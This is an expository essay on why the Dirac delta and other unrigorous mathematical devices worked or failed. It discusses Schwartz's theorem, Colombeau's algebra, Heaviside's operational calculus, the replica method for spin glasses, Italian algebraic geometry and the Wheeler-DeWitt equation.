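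The faulty step can be found by replacing H with a smooth curve S that climbs from 0 to 1 over a tiny interval. The integral of S·S′ is ½ and the integral of S²·S′ is ⅓, whatever the shape of the curve. They differ because S² is smaller than S while the curve is climbing, and S′ is zero everywhere else. The mistake is therefore to replace H² with H. This is harmless in most calculations because the two differ only at a point, but when they are multiplied by δ, only that point matters. Even the value ½ for the integral of Hδ assumes that the spike is the derivative of the same step. A spike slightly to one side would give 0 or 1 instead.

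Schwartz's theorem of 1954 shows that no cleverer definition of the product will avoid such trouble entirely. It says that no associative algebra (a system with addition and a multiplication for which (uv)w = u(vw)) can meet all of these conditions:

- It contains every continuous function on the line, multiplied in the usual way, with the constant function 1 as its unit.
- It has a linear differentiation D that agrees with the ordinary derivative on continuously differentiable functions.
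- D obeys the product rule, D(uv) = (Du)v + u(Dv).
- D²|x| is not zero. (In distribution theory it is 2δ.)

The proof is short. The function x|x| has the ordinary derivative 2|x|, whereas the product rule gives |x| + x·D|x|. Hence x·D|x| = |x|, and differentiating again gives x·D²|x| = 0. Now let g(x) = x(log|x| − 1), with g(0) = 0, which is continuous. The same two steps applied to gx, whose ordinary derivative is 2g + x, give (D²g)·x = 1, so D²g behaves like 1/x. Then

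D²|x| = ((D²g)·x)·D²|x| = (D²g)·(x·D²|x|) = 0,

which contradicts the last condition.

*A non-archimedean Algebra and the Schwartz impossibility theorem* (2014) notes that the theorem still holds if we weaken the first condition slightly, requiring the algebra to preserve only the products of functions with k continuous derivatives, for any fixed k. But Schwartz claimed more than he had proved when he wrote that a general multiplication was impossible in any theory with differentiation and a delta function. Colombeau says that mathematicians believed this for half a century. The theorem rules out only algebras that meet all of its conditions, and later mathematicians built useful algebras by dropping one condition.

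### A delta potential with two answers

Physicists encountered the same product in relativistic quantum mechanics. In Schrödinger's equation, a delta potential gives the wave function ψ a corner but no jump, so δψ is well defined. Dirac's equation for fast-moving particles contains only first derivatives, so ψ jumps at the potential. The equation then contains δ times a discontinuous function, as *Bound states of a one-dimensional Dirac equation with multiple delta-potentials* (2023) points out.

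In *Ambiguities with the relativistic δ-function potential*, Sutherland and Mattis (1981) solved the one-dimensional Dirac equation for two ordinary potentials, each of total strength c, and then narrowed both to a point. The first acts on the wave function separately at each place, as an electric potential does. The second is "separable", meaning that its effect at one place depends on the wave function across the whole interval. Both seem to become cδ(x), and in the non-relativistic theory they give the same results. In Dirac's equation, however, the phase of the wave shifts by c when it crosses the first potential and by 2 arctan(c/2) when it crosses the second.

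For weak potentials the difference is negligible. With an attraction of strength 0.1, the trapped particle's energy is 0.995 times its rest energy for both potentials. At strength 1 it is 0.54 times the rest energy for the first potential and 0.60 for the second. At strength π the first potential lets particles of every energy through without reflection, which the second does not do at any strength. Sutherland and Mattis found no reasonable criterion for choosing between the limits, and wondered whether only experiment could decide.

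A common way to handle the jump is to integrate the equation across it and use the average of ψ on the two sides as ψ(0). *Approximation of one-dimensional relativistic point interactions by regular potentials revised* (2019) describes this procedure, which gives 2 arctan(c/2), the wrong answer for an ordinary narrow potential. This is the same mistake as in the calculation with H² and H³. Inside a narrow potential the wave function is proportional to e^(−icS), where S is again a smooth step, and expanding this gives every power of S. Averaging assigns ½ to the integral of SⁿS′ for every n ≥ 1, but the correct value is 1/(n + 1). The two values agree only for n = 1, so the error is negligible when c is small. Calkin, Kiang and Nogami (1987), in *Proper treatment of the delta function potential in the one-dimensional Dirac equation*, told physics teachers that the usual treatment was incorrect,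 and that for potentials that link different places, the total strength is not enough to determine the answer.

Dirac's advice to use δ only under an integral does not prevent this error, because δ is under an integral throughout. The other factor must also be continuous at the point where δ acts. When it isn't, a physicist has to say which narrow potential δ stands for.

### Products of fields

Such products are hard to avoid in quantum field theory. A field at an exact point is too singular to be an operator, so Arthur Wightman's axiomatic version of the theory, developed from the mid-1950s, treats fields as distributions that assign an operator to each test function. This in effect averages the field over a small region. But the equations for interacting fields multiply them at the same point, and infinite terms such as δ(x)² can appear.

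Physicists deal with the infinities by renormalisation. They cut the theory off at a small distance, absorb the terms that would become infinite into measured quantities such as the electron's mass and charge, and then remove the cutoff. The predictions agree with experiment extremely well, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there are still serious questions about whether the approach is fully rigorous. Henri Epstein and Vladimir Glaser developed a more careful method. It uses the requirement that causes precede effects to restrict which distributions can be multiplied.

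Dirac never accepted the remedies for products of singular distributions. In *That Damned Equation*, a history of an equation in quantum gravity, Blum, Rickles and Thébault (2026) report that he had long been sceptical of renormalisation. He began work on a quantum theory of gravity in the late 1950s, but largely gave it up when he realised that it would need similar treatment of such products. He thought this treatment ad hoc and prone to inconsistency. Although Dirac had used the delta function before it was rigorously defined, he was unwilling to use it where he could not see how to keep it under control.

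### Several foundations for one practice

There are other ways to make δ rigorous besides Schwartz's theory. From 1948 Jan Mikusiński, later with Roman Sikorski, defined distributions by sequences of ordinary functions, much as one can define √2 by the sequence 1, 1.4, 1.41 and so on. Two sequences define the same distribution if, after enough integrations, they approach the same continuous function. For example, n cos(nx) represents zero, although its peaks grow without limit, because integrating it twice gives −cos(nx)/n, which tends to zero. Robinson's infinitesimals also allow δ to be a single function, like Cauchy's curve.

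In 1983 Jean-François Colombeau found a way to multiply all distributions. He gave up Schwartz's first condition, keeping the usual product only for smooth functions. In his algebra H² and H are different objects. The integral of their difference against any test function is infinitesimal, so one can usually ignore the difference, but multiplying it by δ and integrating gives ⅓ − ½ = −1/6. So one can no longer replace H² with H when multiplying by δ, and the contradiction disappears.

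*An existence and uniqueness result about algebras of Schwartz distributions* (Dias, Jorge and Prata, 2023) keeps Schwartz's conditions but applies them to fewer functions. The only functions its algebra must contain are the piecewise smooth ones, and the g of Schwartz's proof is not one of them because its slope is infinite at 0. The paper proves that there is essentially one smallest algebra of this kind made up entirely of distributions. The order of multiplication matters in this algebra, since Hδ = δH would again force δ to be zero.

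| Foundation | What δ is | What δ² is |
|---|---|---|
| Schwartz | a rule acting on test functions | undefined |
| Mikusiński and Sikorski | a class of sequences of functions | undefined |
| Robinson | a function of infinitesimal width | a function with an infinite integral that depends on the curve chosen |
| Colombeau | a class of families of smooth functions | a new object that is not a distribution |
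| Dias and colleagues | a distribution | a distribution |

The different foundations for δ treat δ² differently but give the same results for the calculations that Dirac's rules allowed. *Topics on nonlinear generalized functions* (2011) states that any calculation valid with distributions gives the same result in Colombeau's theory. So the success of Dirac's calculations did not reveal what δ "really" was, because several definitions supported the same practice. Those definitions diverge only where the practice had given no reliable answers.

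In those places an algebra can supply a product, but the relevant product can be chosen only on physical grounds. Colombeau gives an example from tank armour design, where engineers needed simulations because impacts last only microseconds. A simplified model of a shock wave in a solid has three equations, for mass, momentum and the material's response to stress, and the third contains a product of the type Hδ. If all three hold exactly, no shock is possible, and if they all hold only up to infinitesimals, there are infinitely many solutions for the same starting conditions. Colombeau argued that mass and momentum are conserved even inside the shock, which is a few hundred crystal cells thick, whereas experimenters had tested the material's response only on either side of it. Taking the first two equations as exact and the third as approximate gives exactly one solution.

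### Whether physicists had to withdraw anything

Physicists do not seem to have withdrawn any accepted result of quantum mechanics because of Schwartz's theory. The closest case is the relativistic delta potential, where Calkin and colleagues corrected a standard treatment. But Sutherland and Mattis had discovered the ambiguity 36 years after Schwartz's first publication, and they did not need distributions to do so. They solved the equation in two ways and compared the answers.

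Colombeau describes an apparently absurd result that more careful mathematics explained, so physicists did not have to abandon it. They had calculated that the electromagnetic field of a charged black hole moving at the speed of light vanishes, while its energy does not. In Colombeau's algebra the field behaves like the square root of δ, which can be pictured as a box of width w and height 1/√w. As w shrinks to zero, so does the box's area, √w, but squaring the height gives a box whose area is always 1. Similarly, the field is infinitesimal but not zero, and its energy, which depends on the field's square, is finite.

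Blum and colleagues regard the later mathematics as "tangential" to the work of physicists, who care about a lack of rigour when it obstructs a calculation and seldom ask whether mathematicians have since repaired the argument. They also suggest that the record of informal methods may look so good because people forget the ones that nobody managed to make rigorous. The delta function's record may reflect a similar selection effect, since a calculation that produces δ² usually ends in infinity, which physicists would hardly have accepted as a result.

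## Why the delta function gave right answers before it was defined

Schwartz's theory shows that the usual calculations with δ were correct, but nobody could have known this in 1930. McCullough-Benner (2022), in *Applying Unrigorous Mathematics*, separates the question of why it was reasonable to trust such a method at the time from the question of why its results turned out to be true. The answers can differ. For example, a sailor may reasonably trust a chart because it has never failed, but the chart is accurate because somebody surveyed the coast.

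### Limiting the inferences

Dirac's two conditions contradict each other, because the first makes the integral of δ equal to 0 and the second makes it 1. In ordinary logic any statement follows from a contradiction, so a physicist could start from 0 = 1 and derive any value for the energy of a hydrogen atom.

Physicists never derived 0 = 1 from the delta function. To explain why, the philosopher Kevin Davey argues in *Is Mathematical Rigor Necessary In Physics?* (2001) that physicists may use an ill-defined concept so long as they restrict the arguments in which it appears. McCullough-Benner (2022), in *A Robustly Inferential Conception of the Role of Mathematics in Science*, contrasts two methods. Mathematicians follow an *inferentially permissive* method, in which anyone may use any concept and any valid step at any point in a proof. This freedom is valuable in cases such as the proof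 of Fermat's Last Theorem, which used tools from apparently unrelated fields. An *inferentially restrictive* method allows some steps only in some places. The derivation of 0 = 1 uses the values of δ outside an integral, which Dirac's rule forbids, so a physicist who obeys the rule cannot complete it.

The history of δ gives this account some support. Calculations went wrong when physicists multiplied δ by itself or by a function that jumps, as in the relativistic delta potential. Dirac had stated the sifting rule only for continuous functions, so these calculations broke his condition.

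A restriction that people adopt only because it has avoided trouble so far may not avoid the next trouble. Davey replies that considering how mathematics applies to the physical world can sometimes justify a restriction. One possible justification of this kind for Dirac's rule starts from the fact that a real charge has some width, and δ represents a charge too narrow for the width to matter. The integral of a smooth function against the charge hardly depends on its exact width or shape, but the density at its centre does, and so does the integral of the density squared. Because δ contains no information about width or shape, Dirac's rule excludes the questions that the idealisation has made unanswerable. Someone with a new ill-defined device could look for a similar rule by listing what the idealisation leaves out and asking which expressions depend on it.

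### Heaviside's operational calculus

Heaviside had no comparable rule for his *operational calculus*, a method for solving differential equations by algebra. He wrote p for "rate of change with time" and then treated p as if it were a number. McCullough-Benner works through a circuit from Heaviside's *Electromagnetic Theory* (1899). A constant voltage V, switched on at time 0, drives a current I through a resistor and a coil. The resistor takes up a voltage RI. The coil takes up L times the rate of change of the current, or LpI. With H again standing for the step function,

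(R + Lp) I = V H, and so I = V/(R + Lp) H.

Dividing by R + Lp has no obvious meaning, since p is an instruction to differentiate. Heaviside expanded the fraction as he would have done with numbers:

I = (V/R) [(R/L)(1/p) − (R/L)²(1/p²) + (R/L)³(1/p³) − …] H.

Since 1/p ought to undo p, he interpreted it as integration from 0 to t. Integrating H once gives t, twice gives t²/2, and n times gives tⁿ/n!. The series becomes

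I = (V/R) [Rt/L − (Rt/L)²/2! + (Rt/L)³/3! − …] = (V/R)(1 − e^(−Rt/L)).

With 10 volts, 5 ohms and a coil of 1 henry, the current rises towards 2 amperes and reaches 1.26 after a fifth of a second. We can check the formula without trusting the method, because the resistor's share of the voltage, V(1 − e^(−Rt/L)), and the coil's share, V e^(−Rt/L), add up to V at every moment after the switch closes.

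The method needed several restrictions. Differentiating a constant 3 gives 0, and integrating 0 gives 0 rather than 3, so 1/p does not always undo p. Heaviside avoided this problem by working almost only with voltages and currents that are zero until the switch closes. The step function H still caused trouble, because integrating it and then differentiating gives H back, whereas differentiating first gives 0 at every moment except the first, and integrating that seems to give 0. Heaviside therefore treated pH as an impulse whose integral is 1, which is the delta function, and remarked that this property "has to be remembered sometimes". He also used pH only in the algebraic stage of a calculation and removed it before reading off a result.

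Heaviside left other restrictions unstated. He often changed the order of his operators, knowing that this was not always valid, and advised that "reservations should be learnt by experience". His expansion theorem, the main tool for turning expressions in p into functions of time, also fails in some cases, but he thought it useless to try to list the conditions under which it holds. McCullough-Benner describes this approach as restricting inferences only after they have led to a bad result.

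Heaviside went furthest with telegraph cables. For a very long cable with resistance R and capacitance S per unit length, and no leakage or inductance, his algebra gave the current at the near end as

I = √(S/R) · p^½ · V H.

Nobody can differentiate something half a time in the ordinary sense. Heaviside reasoned that the cable does carry a definite current, so p^½ H must mean something. He calculated the same current for a cable of finite length, let the length grow without limit, and got V√(S/(πRt)). Comparing the two results gives

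p^½ H = 1/√(πt).

He called this "only one way in a thousand" of reaching the formula and offered no proof that the other ways would agree. The earlier rule, that applying 1/p n times to H gives tⁿ/n!, provides some independent support for the formula. If n is −½, the result is t^(−½)/(−½)!, and the standard extension of factorials to fractions makes (−½)! equal to √π, so the answer is the same.

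Some of Heaviside's solutions were series whose terms do not add up to any finite number. He correctly recognised that the early terms of some of these series give good approximations, but he called such a series "equivalent" to an ordinary one without defining the word. The engineer John Carson later wrote that each problem needs a separate investigation of the precise sense in which such a series represents the solution. The Royal Society refused to publish Heaviside's work on the subject. Even so, according to McCullough-Benner, no one has credibly challenged Heaviside's physical results.

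McCullough-Benner uses the case to argue that a mathematical representation of the world should be specified by the physical meaning of its symbols, a first description of the system, and a list of permitted inferences. The usual view is that a theory works because some mathematical structure matches the structure of the physical system. That view is hard to apply to Heaviside and Dirac, since an inconsistent theory describes no ordinary structure. On McCullough-Benner's account, a user can leave a dangerous inference off the list without a theory of why it is dangerous. This makes it easier to say what Heaviside was committed to at any time, namely the results he had derived and checked.

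Heaviside argued in his defence that a physicist may use unrigorous processes after testing the accuracy of the results. That is reasonable advice for a new mathematical method only if tests are easy and frequent, and wrong answers are easy to recognise. Circuits met these conditions unusually well.

### Keeping contradictory assumptions apart

Some logicians have tried to describe such reasoning more exactly. Their first example was the early calculus. To find the derivative of x², Newton's generation increased x by a tiny amount ε and divided the change in x² by ε:

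((x + ε)² − x²)/ε = 2x + ε.

They then dropped ε and were left with 2x. Dividing by ε requires that it is not 0, but dropping it treats it as 0. *Chunk and Permeate, a Paraconsistent Inference Strategy. Part I* (Brown and Priest, 2004) puts the contradictory assumptions into separate "chunks" and lets only limited information pass, or "permeate", from one to another. In the first chunk ε is not 0, and the derivative comes out as 2x + ε. This equation passes to the second chunk, where ε is 0, so the derivative is 2x. *Rethinking Inconsistent Mathematics* (Mangraviti, 2023) explains that only equations that give the derivative of some function may pass. The statement that ε is not 0 therefore stays in the first chunk and is never combined with the statement that ε is 0.

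Mortensen, Priest and Benham applied the method to Dirac in *Chunk and Permeate III* (2014). They left the formal rule for what may pass to a more technical paper, but one can be modelled on the rule for the calculus. In the first chunk, let δ be a box just to the right of 0, with a tiny nonzero width w and a height of 1/w. The integral of (3 + x)δ(x) is then 3 + w/2. Only equations for the value of such an integral may pass. In the second chunk w is 0, so the integral is 3, as the sifting rule requires. Neither the height of the box nor the integral of δ² may pass, because both are 1/w, which has no value when w is 0. The rule gives an answer for Hδ, but that answer still depends on where the box is placed.

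The authors disagreed about what the method achieves. Mortensen objected that anyone who believes a conclusion should believe all the premises behind it together, which the method is designed to avoid. On this view, the method can find results but does not justify them, and mathematicians were right to keep looking for a consistent theory of δ. Mangraviti answers that mathematicians have always used problem-solving procedures, and that it would be odd to dismiss most eighteenth-century mathematics as "mere" discovery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inconsistent Mathematics* notes a close parallel with a consistent rival, the modern theory of infinitesimals, which discards the infinitesimal part of an answer at the point where the splitting method sets ε to 0. The entry adds that this equivalence does not show which of the two explains more.

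The answer can also be wrong even when each part is consistent. Physicists who averaged the wave function across a relativistic delta potential never contradicted themselves, but they got the wrong phase shift for an ordinary narrow potential. The splitting method is still a useful check on a new device. It requires the user to write down what each stage of an argument assumes and what the next stage takes from it, which can expose a forbidden step.

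### Explaining success by a later theory

A more obvious explanation is that Dirac's results were truths about distributions. He might have been reasoning about distributions without knowing it, just as a person who has never heard of molecules still refers to H₂O when asking for water. The philosopher Christopher Pincock has suggested this kind of explanation for scientists who do not fully grasp their own concepts. McCullough-Benner applies it to Heaviside, whose methods the mathematician Thomas Bromwich made rigorous from 1916 onwards with what we now call the inverse Laplace transform. This technique uses well-defined integrals to turn differential equations into algebra.

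McCullough-Benner accepts this as a good explanation of why the results were correct, but it cannot explain why it was reasonable to trust them, since neither Heaviside nor Dirac had the later theory. It also leaves open which later theory to choose. The Laplace transform covers the circuit above, but Heaviside's pH needs Schwartz's distributions as well. In Dirac's case, Robinson's infinitesimals and Colombeau's algebra support the same permitted calculations. It seems safer to say that Dirac's rules described how integrals behave as a curve narrows, since all of these theories reproduce that behaviour.

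One objection to explanations of this type is that practice hardly changes when the theory arrives. McCullough-Benner raises it about the calculus, which scientists applied in much the same way before and after Karl Weierstrass gave it a consistent foundation in the nineteenth century. If the practice stayed the same, its success should have the same explanation in both periods. The objection also applies to δ, since physicists still use Dirac's rules and seldom mention test functions. It refutes the idea that physicists succeeded because they knew the theory, but it has limited force against the claim that Dirac was unknowingly right about distributions, because that claim gives the same explanation for 1930 and for today.

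Heaviside's successors also kept using the old method. Bromwich told him in 1919 that operators were easier to use, and that the complex integrals had moved into the footnotes. Heaviside replied that the "wooden headed rigorists" could go hang. Harold Jeffreys, who harshly criticised Heaviside's lack of rigour, wrote in 1927 that the operational method often needed one page where ordinary methods took five, and that it was less prone to human error. The theory did give people a general way to check their work, where Heaviside had appealed to experience. Bromwich advised using operators only for results that one could also derive with the integrals.

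Someone with a new device has no such theory yet, so this account offers little immediate guidance. But it does suggest replacing the device with several well-defined approximations and checking whether they lead to the same answer. Sutherland and Mattis discovered the ambiguity of the relativistic delta potential this way.

### The physicists' own standard, and the failures people forget

Blum and colleagues think that philosophers who ask why unrigorous mathematics works have chosen the wrong standard of rigour. These philosophers use an *external* standard, taken from mathematics, by which an argument is rigorous if someone could routinely translate it into a formal proof. Dirac's success looks like "rigorous magic" by that standard. Physicists also have an *internal* standard, which changes over time and is seldom written down. A concept meets it if it is clear enough to think and calculate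 with. The delta function met this internal standard from the start, so Blum and colleagues see no mystery in its success.

This explains why physicists accepted δ, but not why δ gave true answers. A concept can be easy to calculate with and still mislead, as the averaging rule did. Experiment usually exposes such errors. Physicists can apply their internal standard even where no experiment is in prospect, as with the Wheeler-DeWitt equation of quantum gravity, but meeting the standard is then little evidence of truth. The account also implies, probably correctly, that users of a new device should repair it where its vagueness prevents a calculation or leaves an idea unclear, rather than spend years defining it completely.

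The delta function's success may also need no special explanation if, as Blum and colleagues suggest, people forget the informal methods that failed. Suppose physicists tried fifty ill-defined methods and textbooks kept only the five that worked. A reader of the textbooks would see a perfect record, although nine in ten methods had failed. These numbers are invented, and the true ones seem to be unknown. Until somebody counts the failures, the delta function's success is weak evidence about whether a new informal method will work.

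The selection argument is weaker when applied to δ itself. If δ had survived by luck, it should have started to fail in scattered places as physicists applied it to new problems. Instead it kept working for decades, and its known failures mostly occur when it is multiplied by a discontinuous function or another singular one. Selection can explain why we remember δ, but its reliability must have some other explanation.

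### Shared safeguards and a remaining gap

These accounts disagree about what explanation is needed, but several of them rely on the same safeguards. The first is restricting how the symbol is used, which is central to Davey's and McCullough-Benner's accounts. The splitting method is a formal version of this. The second is being able to remove the symbol. Dirac claimed that anyone could rewrite his equations without δ, and Heaviside's procedure ended by removing p, leaving an ordinary formula that others could test. The third is comparison with observation or known results, which Heaviside needed most because his restrictions were the least systematic.

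None of the accounts explains how to tell in advance that a set of restrictions is sufficient. McCullough-Benner's explanation of Dirac's success applies "provided the problematic concepts really do behave in the desired way". Schwartz's theory now proves that they do for δ. Before that proof, Dirac had a plausible general claim and a growing number of successful calculations, and Heaviside had mainly the calculations. Both worked on problems where a bad inference was likely to produce an infinity, a contradiction or a number that disagreed with a measurement. Where a wrong conclusion looks just like a right one, nobody can learn the restrictions by experience, so an argument has to rely more on the other two safeguards.

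## Other cases from physics and mathematics: successes, failures and a disputed theorem

The delta function's success does not show how often such devices work, and four other cases turned out differently. A trick for disordered magnets gave first a wrong answer and later a right one, a school of geometers published false theorems alongside true ones, and an equation for quantum gravity has remained ill-defined since the 1960s. In the fourth case, the mathematics was rigorous, but physicists drew a false conclusion from it. These cases are well known, not randomly chosen, so they can't be used to estimate a success rate. They are more useful for seeing what exposed errors and what kept them hidden.

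### The replica method

A spin glass is an alloy, such as gold with a few per cent of iron, whose magnetic atoms ("spins") freeze in a disordered pattern. The interaction between two spins favours pointing the same way or opposite ways, depending on the distance between them, and these interactions conflict. Parisi (2023), in *Nobel Lecture*, compares the spins to dinner guests. John and Fred want to share a table, and so do Fred and Bob, but John and Bob hate each other.

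In 1975 David Sherrington and Scott Kirkpatrick proposed a simplified model in which each of N spins is +1 or −1 and every pair interacts with a random strength. To find the model's energy and entropy, one needs the average of log Z over the random strengths. Here Z, the partition function, is a sum with one term for each arrangement of the spins, in which arrangements of low energy count for more. The average of log Z is hard to calculate. The averages of Z, Z², Z³ and so on are much easier, because Zⁿ is the partition function of n identical copies, or *replicas*, of the magnet. Sam Edwards and Philip Anderson had just connected the two with the identity

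log Z = the limit of (Zⁿ − 1)/n as n shrinks to 0.

The identity itself is correct. For Z = 10, the right side is 2.329 at n = 0.01 and 2.305 at n = 0.001, and log 10 is 2.303. But Parisi says of the method, "It is clear that we are cheating". The calculation with replicas gives the average of Zⁿ only for whole numbers n, and physicists then use the resulting formula for fractional n near 0. The values at whole numbers do not determine the values in between. For example, adding sin(πn) to the formula changes nothing at n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, but it changes the limit by π. Physicists also let N go to infinity before n goes to 0, without proving that the order makes no difference.

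Sherrington and Kirkpatrick also assumed *replica symmetry*, meaning that every pair of replicas is equally similar, with a single number q measuring the similarity. This seemed natural because the replicas are interchangeable. But their solution has an entropy of −1/(2π), or about −0.16, per spin at absolute zero, as *The Sherrington-Kirkpatrick spin glass model in the presence of a random field* (2014) records. Entropy is roughly the logarithm of the number of arrangements available to the magnet. There is always at least one arrangement, so the entropy cannot be less than log 1 = 0.

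Sherrington and Kirkpatrick pointed out the problem in their first paper. In *50 years of spin glass theory* (2025), they recall that it "signalled a serious procedural error", and that their 1978 computer simulations also gave a lower minimum energy than the calculation.

According to *The Renormalization Group for Disordered Systems* (2013), some physicists blamed the error on the replica trick's unrigorous steps. But in 1978 Jairo de Almeida and David Thouless traced it to replica symmetry. Parisi explains that the symmetric solution is stable when n is above a threshold and unstable below it. The threshold lies between 0 and 1, so nobody could have found the problem by studying a whole number of replicas.

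Parisi's 1979 repair was even less rigorous than the original. Others had tried sorting the n replicas into groups of m, with replicas in the same group more alike than replicas in different groups. Parisi let m be a fraction, which could mean dividing n replicas into 2n groups of half a replica each. He thought this was crazy but decided to check the results first and worry about the meaning later. The energy now agreed with simulations, and the entropy at absolute zero rose to −0.01. A referee wrote, in Parisi's paraphrase, that the approach made no sense but that the numbers were reasonable, so the paper could appear. Parisi then divided the groups into smaller and smaller groups without end, which made the entropy exactly 0.

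The final formula has a function q(x) in place of the number q and no longer contains fractional replicas. Parisi did not work out what x means until 1983. It is the probability that two copies of the magnet have a similarity of at most q, which explains why x had to lie between 0 and 1.

Simulations supported the formula, but they could not rule out a still more complicated solution. Parisi doubted that anyone would find a proof, but mathematicians eventually did, as Chatterjee (2026) describes in *Michel Talagrand and the Rigorous Theory of Mean Field Spin Glasses*. Francesco Guerra gradually transformed the model into a simpler, hierarchical one that he could solve, and showed that a certain quantity can change in only one direction during the transformation. This proved that Parisi's formula is a bound on the true answer. Michel Talagrand proved the opposite bound in a 2006 paper, so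 the formula is exact. Mathematicians had already shown that the 1975 solution is correct at high temperatures for a magnet with no external field.

These proofs replace the replica trick with inequalities, and Parisi reported in 2023 that nobody could turn the original method into a proof. For the delta function, by contrast, Schwartz justified the method as well as the answers. Anyone who applies the replica method to a new problem therefore still relies on its good track record. *A rigorous quasipolynomial-time classical algorithm for SYK thermal expectations* (2026) calls it "powerful but non-rigorous". *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses it with replica symmetry, the assumption that failed in 1975, but cites rigorous work showing that the assumption holds for this type of calculation.

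The 1975 error was noticed immediately because entropy has a lower limit regardless of how it is calculated. If the mistake had instead made the entropy too high by 0.16, the result would have looked reasonable, and only the simulations would have revealed the error.

### The Italian school of algebraic geometry

Around 1900 a group of Italian mathematicians led by Guido Castelnuovo, Federigo Enriques and later Francesco Severi studied algebraic surfaces, the two-dimensional shapes that polynomial equations define. Their classification of these surfaces was a major achievement of twentieth-century mathematics, although many of their proofs do not meet modern standards.

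*Objectivity and Rigor in Classical Italian Algebraic Geometry* (De Toffoli and Fontanari, 2022) quotes Castelnuovo's account of how the Italian geometers worked. They collected examples in two imaginary display cases, one for surfaces that behaved much as curves do and one for surfaces full of exceptions. They guessed at properties common to both, tested the guesses on new examples, and only then looked for a proof. Enriques sometimes did not feel the need for one. After he and his student Fabio Conforto had failed to prove a statement, Conforto told him on a walk that he could not see why it was true. Enriques pointed his stick at a little dog on a window sill and said it was as if Conforto couldn't see the dog. They put the statement in their book, and Conforto wrote in 1947 that it perhaps still lacked a satisfactory proof.

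The school's best-known gap was in a theorem about how freely a curve can move on a surface. In a proof published in 1904, Enriques showed that the curve could take an infinitely small step in the required number of independent directions, and assumed that each step was the start of a real movement. According to Mumford (2011), in *Intuition and Rigor and Enriques's Quest*, everyone accepted the proof until someone objected to this assumption. Enriques later explained the difficulty with two surfaces that touch along a line, as a can lying on its side touches a table. If the can has a radius of 1, the gap between can and table at a distance of 0.001 from the line is only about 0.0000005, because the gap grows with the square of the distance. If we ignore squares of small quantities, there is no gap, and the line of contact seems free to move sideways while staying on both surfaces, although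 it cannot actually move.

Henri Poincaré proved the theorem by other means in 1910, so the theory built on it was safe, but the Italians still wanted a geometric proof. Enriques offered one in 1936 and called it "fully rigorous", but Castelnuovo, editing his friend's last book, wrote that the argument had many gaps. Mumford thinks that Enriques had the right ideas but no definition of an "infinitely near" curve, and so did not know which arguments about such curves were allowed. Dirac had a rule for where his undefined symbol could appear, but Enriques had no similar rule for these curves, which Alexander Grothendieck's theory of schemes later made precise.

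Later mathematicians also found that the theorem is false in number systems where adding 1 to itself p times gives 0, for some prime number p. A correct proof must therefore use some fact about ordinary numbers that fails in these systems. One such fact is that we can divide by 1 × 2 × 3 × … × n for any n, as the series for the exponential function requires. In the other systems this product is 0 once n reaches p. Geometers who had worked only with ordinary numbers had no reason to notice that they were relying on such a fact.

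Some of Severi's claims needed a better proof, and others were false:

- In 1921 he argued that all plane curves of a given degree and genus (roughly, number of holes) belong to a single family. *On the Severi problem in arbitrary characteristic* (2020) reports that his proof had a gap and that the question stayed open for more than 60 years, until Joe Harris settled it in Severi's favour, following the general line of Severi's approach.
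- He made a similar assertion about curves in spaces of higher dimension, for which several mathematicians have found counterexamples. But *On the Hilbert scheme of linearly normal curves in $\mathbb{P}^r$* (2019) says that Severi may have had a narrower statement in mind, so it is not even certain what he was claiming.
- In 1946 he published a supposed proof that a surface of degree 6 has at most 52 nodes, points where it looks like the tip of a double cone. The encyclopedia article *Italian school of algebraic geometry* notes that a surface now called the Barth sextic has 65.

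Severi also made a famous conjecture that was wrong. He showed in 1915 that for genus up to 10, a formula with freely chosen parameters can produce almost every curve, and he conjectured the same for every genus. *Birational aspects of the geometry of M_g* (2008) says that mathematicians widely believed the conjecture until 1982, when Harris and Mumford showed that it is "maximally wrong". No such formula exists for any genus from 24 upwards, so the cases that Severi could check were misleading.

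Mumford writes that Enriques's intuitions never seemed to fail him, unlike Severi's. *Francesco Severi* (2018) finds Mumford rather hard on Severi, perhaps because Mumford's teacher, Oscar Zariski, was close to Enriques and disliked Severi. Either way, both men trusted their intuition, and nobody could have told from their confidence alone which of them to believe.

These errors lasted for decades partly because a false theorem about surfaces seldom leads to anything as obviously absurd as a negative entropy. Somebody usually has to construct a counterexample, which can be as hard as proving a theorem. The geometers' way of working also made errors harder to find. De Toffoli and Fontanari argue that any trained person can check a rigorous proof, but a colleague who did not "see" what Enriques saw had nothing to check. Severi would not accept that his arguments were inadequate, and the status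 of some results was bitterly disputed. By the 1940s mathematicians elsewhere had begun to doubt the foundations of the whole subject, including the parts that were sound.

Castelnuovo had handled an unproved idea better. In 1889 he solved a problem using a counting principle that he could not prove. He said so, explaining that science benefits if authors state explicitly "what we admit and what we prove". Readers therefore knew which step needed a proof, and Felix Klein supplied one three years later.

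### The Wheeler-DeWitt equation

John Wheeler and Bryce DeWitt wanted to describe gravity with a wave function Ψ that depends on the shape of three-dimensional space instead of the position of a particle. The equation that Ψ should satisfy, which DeWitt published in 1967, can be written schematically as

(G δ²/δg² + √g R) Ψ = 0.

Here g describes distances at each point of space, R is the curvature, G is built from g, and δ/δg is the rate of change of Ψ as the shape of space changes at one point. (This δ has nothing to do with Dirac's.)

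Blum and colleagues describe several ways in which the equation is ill-defined, one of which concerns the order of multiplication. The first term contains products like q²p², where q is similar to a position and p to a momentum. In classical physics q²p² and pq²p are the same, but in quantum mechanics p means "differentiate and multiply by −iħ". Applied to the function f(x) = x, q²p² gives 0, because the second derivative of x is 0, whereas pq²p gives −2ħ²x. DeWitt had argued for the second order in 1952, but in 1967 he used the first and said that the choice did not matter. In a field theory the order seems to matter a great deal, because both factors act at the same point and the difference between the two orders is infinite. DeWitt hoped that renormalisation would absorb the difference. He told Wheeler that the problem was "a red herring whose only function is to delay real progress",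 but he could not prove it.

Another difficulty is getting probabilities from Ψ. One would have to integrate over shapes of space instead of positions, and nobody has satisfactorily defined this integral. Wheeler was not even sure which shapes to include, because part of the information in a shape seems to play the role of time.

Physicists have not resolved these problems in about sixty years, and Blum and colleagues think it plausible that the equation cannot be made rigorous. DeWitt later called it "that damned equation" and said it belonged in the dustbin of history. Other physicists have still used it for simple models of the early universe.

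No one can currently tell whether the equation is a good guide to quantum gravity. Humans will probably be unable to run experiments that could test it, even in the distant future. It does agree, at least formally, with Einstein's theory of gravity when quantum effects are negligible, because physicists can derive it from a version of that theory. But they cannot use this agreement to determine which order of multiplication is right. In the example above, the two orders differ by a term containing ħ², which disappears when quantum effects do.

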